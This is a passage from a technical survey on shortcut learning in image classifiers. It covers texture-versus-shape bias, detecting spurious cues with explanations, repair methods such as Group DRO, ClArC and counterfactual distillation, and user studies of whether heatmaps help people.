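DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks that had seemed highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, they computed heatmaps with expected gradients and used a generator to turn X-rays of healthy patients into X-rays that the network classified as COVID-19, and the reverse. Both methods indicated that the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so these details revealed the source.

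ImageNet also contains many shortcuts. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) split the internal activity behind each class score into components, and people looked at the images that activated each component most. If these images showed, for example, bird feeders for the class "hummingbird", the researchers collected photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds. Classifiers often predicted the class from the cue alone. The earlier test for freight cars and graffiti uses the same idea.

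### Shortcuts that come with a pretrained model

Many developers now train only a small classifier on top of a large encoder, a network that has already learned to turn images into lists of numbers. The encoder may have learned from unlabeled images, so it might seem unable to pick up a cue that is merely correlated with a label.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found that unsupervised models can learn shortcuts. They adapted explanation methods to models that measure how similar two images are or how unusual an image is, and found unintended cues in both kinds. For instance, a model that detected faulty products responded partly to fine noise in the pixels. It missed more faults when the user changed the program that resized the photographs, even though the resized photographs looked the same to a person.

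Encoders also record how an image was made. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) recovered details of the camera and image compression from the encoders' output, even where a person would see no difference. These traces improved object recognition when they were correlated with the object's class and worsened it when the correlation was reversed. In pathology, Bender and colleagues point to large pretrained models that encode the scanner type and the laboratory's tissue preparation, which makes diagnoses based on these models less accurate.

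A trace in the encoder is only a potential shortcut. The last step of training can easily pick it up from the encoder's output, but whether the finished classifier uses it depends on the data for that step. A developer therefore has to test the finished classifier, even if someone else has audited the encoder.

### Texture and shape

The cues described so far are each specific to one collection, but researchers have also asked whether networks in general rely more on some kinds of evidence than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

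A year earlier, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* had reached a slightly different conclusion, that texture was about as strong a cue as shape in its tests. The networks used short pieces of outline but did not seem to detect how the pieces fit together. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, which reviews this early work, reports that the networks classified a teapot with the texture of a golf ball by its texture, and that in one test networks recognized about 40% of silhouettes.

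Later studies criticized the tests that use pictures with conflicting cues. A network that answers "elephant" for a cat shape with elephant texture may still be good at recognizing cats by shape, but the test does not measure how good. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) therefore uses pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made of the same small pieces, arranged differently. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both objects, which it cannot do from the pieces alone.

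Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much worse people and networks performed. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, though newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, medical models on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

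People are still far better than networks at recognising objects from their overall shape alone. In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes, some into patches of texture such as fur without an outline, and some into many small copies of the object, which keep its details but destroy its overall outline. None of the networks matched the human pattern across all conditions, and all did worse than people on the silhouettes.

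AI tools can still recognize some silhouettes. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), they recognized the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues, where only an outer contour showed the shape. The networks classified 35% correctly by shape and 27% by texture. People classified 87% correctly when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture. The tasks were not identical, but by this count the networks no longer showed a texture bias and were much worse than people at recognizing shape.

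Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks will remain biased towards texture whatever data they learn from, because of their architecture. But in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with randomly replaced textures, and it chose shape over texture about 81% of the time when the two conflicted. This counts against the strong version of Kayyam's claim. The argument is more convincing for overall shape, since a network can do well on this test by using local pieces of outline.

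Texture is a less clear case of a shortcut than a source tag. Fur is relevant evidence of whether an animal is a cat, but a classifier that relies on it uses too little of the available evidence. Such a classifier still fails in the same way as one with a shortcut when the texture is missing or belongs to something else, and testing it on photographs of ordinary cats will not reveal this.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

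The source tag and the blue stripes are evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody was looking for. These examples don't show how often explanations do this, because researchers publish only the shortcuts they find and have no count of those they miss. Measuring the success rate requires planting shortcuts and checking whether the explanation method exposes them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether three kinds of explanation could reveal learned shortcuts: heatmaps, tests for concepts, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a decision. They added artefacts to medical images and photographs of dogs, then trained networks that demonstrably relied on those artefacts. They assumed that the person using the explanation did not know the artefact and so could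 not compare images with and without it.

Under this condition, the explanations were ineffective at exposing the shortcut, especially when it was a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that the network relied on an artefact it did not use. Someone who trusts them can therefore approve a classifier that has learned a shortcut or reject one that has not.

These results are consistent with the earlier successes. The tag and the stripes are visible, small relative to the picture, and always in much the same place. A person who sees a heatmap concentrated in an empty corner knows that something is wrong, even if they hadn't suspected it. The ink around a mole would probably stand out too. But a blur, a camera's noise pattern or a slight change of colour is spread over the whole picture, and the heatmap for a classifier that uses it can look normal.

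SpRAy inherits this weakness from the heatmaps and has two others. Delzer and Bender tested it on artificial and real image collections in which the shortcut predicted the label almost perfectly, and report that it struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. Step 2 of the method helps explain the first difficulty. After the heatmaps are shrunk to a grid, two count as similar if their relevance is in the same cells. Images with the same cue in different places can therefore be split among many groups, and images with different cues in the same place can be grouped together.

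The second difficulty follows from step 3. In a class with 500 images, the program links every heatmap to its six nearest neighbours, because the logarithm of 500 is about 6. If only five of the images lack the cue, each of their heatmaps has only four others of its kind, so at least two of its links must go to the remaining 495. The five exceptions therefore cannot form a separate group, however different their heatmaps are. Linking each heatmap to fewer neighbours would help, but the user would have to know that such a small group exists.

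A developer would also have to use those same five images to test whether the classifier works without the cue, and five are too few to measure accuracy. If they come from the same hospital or picture library as the rest, they may share other cues. The developer needs new images from a different source, or has to make them by editing the cue out, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

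## Correcting a classifier that relies on a shortcut

A developer needs images without the cue both to repair a classifier and to measure how heavily it depends on the cue. Suppose a test set contains 100 horse photographs, 95 with a source tag and 5 without. A classifier that correctly labels only the tagged photographs still has an accuracy of 95%.

Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by class and cue, and compute the accuracy in each. Average group accuracy gives every group the same weight, so here it is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies, here 0%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group. Only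 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

### Changing the data or the weight of each group

The simplest repair is to delete the images with the cue and train again. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out that this also discards whatever else the classifier could have learned from those images. They prefer to add the cue to images of the other classes until it is equally common in every class and no longer predicts the label. When the cue is an opaque tag, adding it to an image is easier than removing it, because the tag has overwritten the pixels beneath it.

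Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, leaves the images alone and changes what training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all images. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize max(L₁, L₂, …), where L_g is the average loss in group g.

Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 on the 95 tagged horses and 2 on the 5 untagged ones, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.5. The first has the lower average loss, 0.195 against 0.31, so ordinary training would select it. Group DRO would select the second because its worst group loss is 0.5 instead of 2.

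Group DRO fails if the network is large enough to memorize the few exceptions, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is nothing left to improve. On the hair photographs, it initially had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorization. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training, but overall accuracy was lower for Group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 95.8%. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image.

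Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) based the method on an experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds, but about 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight.

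DFR can't help if the last layer no longer receives the cue and the object separately. The two-region classifier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.6h − 0.9t), is an extreme case because its last layer receives only one hidden neuron's output. That output is 0 for a horse with a tag, 0.1 for a tag alone, 0.4 for a horse alone and 1 for neither. The value for a tag alone lies between the values for the two horse pictures, so no new weight and threshold can separate horses from the rest. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that real networks also sometimes discard important properties before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by refitting on features from all layers.

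### Penalizing attention to the wrong pixels

Explanations allow a more targeted repair. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a person marks the pixels that should not matter, and training penalizes the classifier for being sensitive to them. For one image, the loss is

L = classification loss + λ₁ × Σ_d (A_d × ∂(Σ_k log p_k)/∂x_d)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²,

where A_d is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 otherwise, p_k is the probability of class k, and θ stands for the network's weights. The middle term is large if changing a marked pixel would change the probabilities. The last term keeps the weights small.

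Ross and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Penalizing the network's sensitivity to the squares raised accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

The penalty uses a gradient, so it can have no effect where the classifier's output is saturated. If the developer of the two-region classifier marks the tag only in photographs of tagged horses, the penalty is already zero and training changes nothing. In pictures with neither region, the derivative for the tag is 0.9, so the developer would also have to mark the empty corner in those pictures.

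A mask also doesn't help when the cue covers the whole picture. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened hand X-rays of one age group and trained a network to estimate age. When all the test images were brightened, the network's accuracy was 49.8% both before and after the mask-based repair.

### Removing a direction from the network

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that work on a layer's activity instead of the pixels. They first compute a concept vector v, the direction that represents the cue, from images with and without the cue. These images should all come from one class, or v will partly represent the class.

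The method used to compute v affects how well it matches the change in activity that a cue causes. Dreyer and colleagues measured this match by planting cues themselves. For one network, vectors based on the covariance between activity and cue had a similarity of over 90% with the actual change, while vectors from linear classifiers had a similarity below 60%.

Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, sets the activity a along this direction to a fixed value:

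a′ = a + (v · (z − a))v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average activity for images without the cue. If h and t are the layer's activity in the two-region classifier, v is (0, 1) and t becomes 0 for every picture. The score is then 0.6 for any horse and 0 for anything else. This removes the shortcut, but with the old threshold of 0.7 the classifier would never predict "horse". Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it right in all four cases. Real networks may likewise need some further training of the layers after the projection.

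Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the projection assumes everything else the network needs lies at right angles to v. When this assumption is wrong, accuracy can fall sharply. In a hair-colour experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, where the cue was a shirt collar, P-ClArC lowered one network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 93.7% to 56.6%. The projection also applies to every class, so removing a planted timestamp made the network worse at recognizing digital clocks.

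Their own method, Right Reason ClArC or RR-ClArC, leaves the activity as it is and trains the later layers with an extra penalty,

(∇f(a) · v)²,

where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activity. This is the squared sensitivity to the concept. A developer can apply it to selected classes, so digital clocks can keep their digits. On the brightened X-rays it raised accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7%, and on the collar task it left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged.

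### Teaching with counterfactual images

None of these repairs gives the classifier new examples of the cases it gets wrong. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, which *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced, generates them:

1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual image that receives a different decision.
2. Ask a teacher, usually a human expert, whether the true class has changed.
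3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

For a tagged horse, the two-region classifier's counterfactual has no tag. The teacher still sees a horse, so CFKD adds the picture to the training data as a "horse" without a tag, the kind of example that was missing. The teacher does not need to know about the tag beforehand. CFKD can also work when the collection contains no exceptions, whereas Group DRO and DFR need some images from every group.

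To check that the improvement came from the teacher's judgement and not from the extra images, Bender and colleagues tried a teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. The classifier then did no better than guessing. The improvement also depended on the generator. On tissue images from two hospitals, average group accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with counterfactuals from SCE, but fell to 48.4% with those from DiME.

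### The April 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs under deliberately difficult conditions. They used five image collections, each with two classes and one known cue, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each version.

Four of the five collections had two constructed versions, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the cue. In the asymmetric version, 50% of one class and 2% of the other had it. Each rare group had only eight images for training and two for validation, which is used to choose settings. In the fifth collection, 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size correlated naturally with its stage of growth.

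The table shows average group accuracy on test images, in percent, when the methods that need group labels received the true ones.

| Task (cue) | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Same, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling (watermark opacity), symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
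| Same, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Same, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour (hospital's colour cast), symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Same, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicle stage (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
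| Average | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

The three methods based on explanations had the highest averages, and CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. It was also the only method that clearly helped with blond hair, where the cue is complex. But it did not improve average group accuracy on the asymmetric tumour images, and worst-group accuracy there fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because it takes a pathologist to judge whether a generated tissue image is right. Even successful repairs were often incomplete. On the symmetric smiling task, for example, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%, which is still close to guessing.

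In practice, developers do not have the true group labels. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which groups heatmaps by similarity. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, even though they knew what the cue was and sorted the clusters by hand. On the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. The averages over the five usable versions were as follows.

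| Labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 69.6 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| From SpRAy | 65.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 85.0 (needs none) |

RR-ClArC was the least dependable. On the follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unrepaired classifier.

There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Bender helped develop CFKD, and both researchers had co-written the 2025 paper on it, which contains several of the same results. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on images without the correlation, so CFKD used information that the other methods did not.

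The test conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage. The recommended procedure is to refit on images held out from training, but here DFR had to use 32 training images on most tasks. The network usually classified these correctly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR came within about one percentage point of CFKD. A developer who has a few hundred labelled exceptions should therefore still try DFR first, since it takes much less computation than generating four counterfactuals for every image.

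### Choosing settings with two counterexamples

Most of these methods have settings, such as the layer to work on or the strength of a penalty, and developers normally keep the settings that do best on the validation images. With two images in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right about half of the group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 settings that are all this poor, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

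1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

The settings that worked best on the validation images did not always work best on the test images. On the asymmetric hair task, P-ClArC did best on the validation images with a projection after the first layer, but did best on the test images with one after the sixth. On the follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6%, while one that differed only in how it computed the direction would have scored 81.1%. Group DRO was more consistent, probably because it had fewer settings to try.

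Ordinary validation accuracy is not a reliable guide for tuning the correction, since the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the classification loss. CFKD uses feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Neither method needs exceptions to the shortcut, but collecting more of them is better. With 50 images in a group, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points, compared with 35 for two images.

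### Checking the repair

The most direct way to check a repair is to add the cue to some new images, remove it from others, and see whether the scores still change. A new heatmap is weaker evidence, especially if the repair used the same kind of explanation. Anders and colleagues warn that training against an explanation can change the explanation without changing what the classifier relies on.

A classifier can also stop using one shortcut and start using another. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, two rules about pixel colours both predicted the label, and the network always learned the one about the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in 50 images was enough to make it switch to the other rule. Both rules were valid, but the penalty would have worked the same way if the second had been a shortcut. The older horse classifier, which used hurdles as well as tags, could pass every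 test involving the tag and still fail to recognise a horse in a field.

The developer therefore has to search the repaired classifier for shortcuts as if it were new, and test it on images from another source. Counterfactuals are useful for this search because they don't require a list of suspected shortcuts. In the examples that Bender and colleagues show, the counterfactuals for follicles changed the size before the repair with CFKD and the inner cells after it. Those for blond hair changed the make-up before the repair and the hair colour after it. These are single examples, so a developer should have an expert judge a larger sample of counterfactuals from images that were not used in the repair.

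## Testing whether explanations help people

An expert who judges counterfactual images, or a developer who reads a heatmap, has to draw the right conclusion from them. Even a faithful explanation may fail at this point, so researchers test explanations on people. Their experiments set participants one of four tasks:

- predict what the classifier will decide about a new image
- notice that a decision is wrong
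- choose the better of two classifiers
- make a better decision, such as a diagnosis, with the classifier's help.

An explanation can help with one task and not with another. The two-region classifier predicts "horse" whenever the source tag is visible. Anyone who can recognize a horse will notice all its mistakes without an explanation. But someone who assumes that it detects horses will wrongly predict two of its four decisions, those for the untagged horse and for the tag on its own. A heatmap that highlighted the tag could correct this assumption, but it wouldn't help the person spot mistakes.

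### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier with a planted fault. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

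| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The study also didn't include a reliable classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations lower trust only in unreliable classifiers.

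A second experiment asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first was more accurate on the usual test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a separate set of websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People who compared explanations from both were good at picking the second, which they would have rejected if they had gone by accuracy on the usual test set.

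### Predicting the classifier's decisions

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the husky and wolf task again with a stricter design and added two other tasks. Their 1,150 online participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions, predicted its decisions on seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method while studying. A seventh group saw no explanations, and an eighth saw maps of eye-catching regions computed without the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap might have revealed the decision without explaining it.

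The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests, for five of the eight groups.

| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves of two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

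Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad reliably helped with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reliably helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. A method's score on an automatic deletion test did not predict how useful the method was.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Viewers can learn nearly everything about the husky classifier from a highlight on the snow, but a highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show them which property of the ear matters. Measurements of visual similarity fit this account, but they come from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

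In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict the responses of single neurons instead of a classifier's decisions. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

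The nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Neurons were no easier to predict in larger or more accurate networks, or in networks trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None of the newer networks had neurons that were easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest network. Synthetic feature visualizations helped less than photographs for every network tested with both.

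Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. The study does not show whether the features of a sparse autoencoder would be easier to predict.

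### Noticing mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three self-explaining models in 19 experiments with 50 online participants each. For birds, participants saw one prediction with its explanation, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Depending on the method, they believed 66.0% to 75.6% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% to 67.2% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so they would have judged only 52.6% of an equal mix correctly.

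The researchers call this confirmation bias. But they had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation gives people nothing to judge. The experiment therefore shows that explanations did little to expose mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the explanations caused the misplaced belief.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier's prediction was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. The heatmaps therefore helped only when accepting the classifier's prediction would also have given the correct answer.

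Some self-explaining models compare parts of an image with patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in tests of these models could not see how strongly the model rated each match, so they were not following its actual reasoning. This objection does not affect the Grad-CAM results.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included a group that saw no explanations. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw one kind of explanation each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

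| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Optimized mask | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most prominent object, computed without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| The three most similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar training images worked reliably better than Grad-CAM. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, the three pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird did not have. For dog breeds, people did reliably worse with similar images or optimized masks than with no explanation. Lay people often cannot tell two similar breeds apart, so three pictures of the wrong breed can seem to confirm the classifier's label.

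### How the mix of images changes the result

In that table, a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes on adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs with the usual mix of correct and incorrect labels, in which most are correct. In that estimate, accuracy on dog breeds was highest with similar training images, at 82.9%, although these images had been harmful in the first comparison.

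Explanations could produce such a reversal by making people more willing to accept labels. Suppose an explanation contains no information but makes people accept an extra 5% of labels, right or wrong. If the classifier is right about 80% of images, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 percentage points. If it is right about only a third, their accuracy falls by about 1.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that people tended to accept more labels with explanations, except the map of the most prominent object. A study should therefore report accuracy separately for correct and wrong predictions.

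The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on what it is compared with. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. Heatmap users therefore did up to 8 points better than the program, but only up to 4 points better than people who saw no explanation. Even those 4 points may have little to do with explaining the classifier, because people shown the heatmap computed without the classifier also beat the program by at least 6 points.

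### Why ratings are not enough

People like explanations even when they gain little from them. Participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their results.

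Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave their highest rating to explanations that combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report. However, across all the methods tested, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses.

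People may rate an explanation highly because it fits what they already believe, so a heatmap that hid the two-region classifier's use of the tag could still get a high rating. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classifier. Their ratings can show which heatmaps people prefer, but not whether the students could predict the classifier's output or catch its mistakes.

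Other recent studies test whether people can read an explanation:

- In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named an object from a masked image, then chose the clearest heatmap.
- In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants decided which object in a photograph a heatmap referred to.
- De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, had 72 participants name concepts and find the image that did not belong.
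- Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, showed 176 participants explanations of a classifier of facial expressions for fractions of a second. At 33 milliseconds, people recognized the predicted expression more often from a sketch than from the original photograph.

These tests are a sensible first step, because people can't use an explanation they can't read. But a picture can be easy to read because it shows the classifier's prediction. The program in *SketchXplain*, for example, adjusts each sketch to match the predicted expression, so a viewer can name the prediction without learning what led to it.

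### Doctors and other experts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied concept bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. These models first predict named properties, such as "plaque" for a skin condition, and then use them to predict the class. Users can correct a property with a slider and watch the prediction change, which the researchers call an intervention.

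Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images. All had the concepts and sliders, and half also had heatmaps. Accuracy was 75.0% without heatmaps and 81.7% with them, a difference of four answers out of 60. The one-sided p-value was 0.09, so the result is compatible with no effect. If accuracy varied as much between participants, a study would need about 23 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size. The experiment also can't show whether the concepts helped, because everyone had them.

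A second study by Furby and colleagues did include groups without explanations. In it, 104 mostly non-expert participants played blackjack with advice from a model. Concept explanations raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Players agreed with the model more often in games where they used the sliders (86.7% against 77.1%), but slider users did not play reliably better. The researchers see a risk of over-trust here, meaning that people may rely on a model more than its accuracy justifies.

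The doctors showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases where they used the sliders and 81.8% of the cases where they did not. The model diagnosed about 70% of the images correctly. In both studies, people chose whether to use the sliders. The images or games in which they used them may already have differed from the rest, so the effect of the sliders remains uncertain.

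Several medical studies suggest that the benefit depends on experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reviews a trial in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. In another, radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones that compared it to typical examples. The result for lay people on ImageNet was the opposite, perhaps because a radiologist already knows what a disease looks like and mainly needs to know where to look.

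Doctors' stated opinions of AI can also differ from how they use it. The same review describes clinicians who expressed scepticism about AI advice but followed it anyway. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists marked the relevant areas of images themselves and rated their trust in the model's heatmaps. Such a study can show whether experts and heatmaps agree on a location, but showing that heatmaps improve diagnosis would require examining the diagnoses doctors make.

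### Designing a small study

With a modest number of people, a developer can test an explanation method on a particular classifier. The following plan, based largely on Colin and colleagues' design, tests whether heatmaps help people predict a horse classifier's outputs.

1. **Choose images that separate the possible rules.** Include untagged horses and tags without horses, since otherwise people who think the classifier looks for horses will predict it perfectly. Show correct and wrong decisions equally often, so that knowing about horses is not enough.
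2. **Assign people at random to three groups.** One sees no explanations, one sees maps computed without the classifier, and one sees the real heatmaps. Each person should be in only one group, because people improve with practice.
3. **Teach with explanations and test without them.** Fifteen images for study and 21 for testing, in three rounds, take most people less than ten minutes. Let participants look back at the study images during the tests, so that the result does not depend on memory.
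4. **Add a few questions with obvious answers.** Decide beforehand how many of these a participant may get wrong before you exclude their data.
5. **Compare the real heatmaps with both controls.** If the maps that ignore the classifier help just as much, the benefit does not come from information about the classifier.

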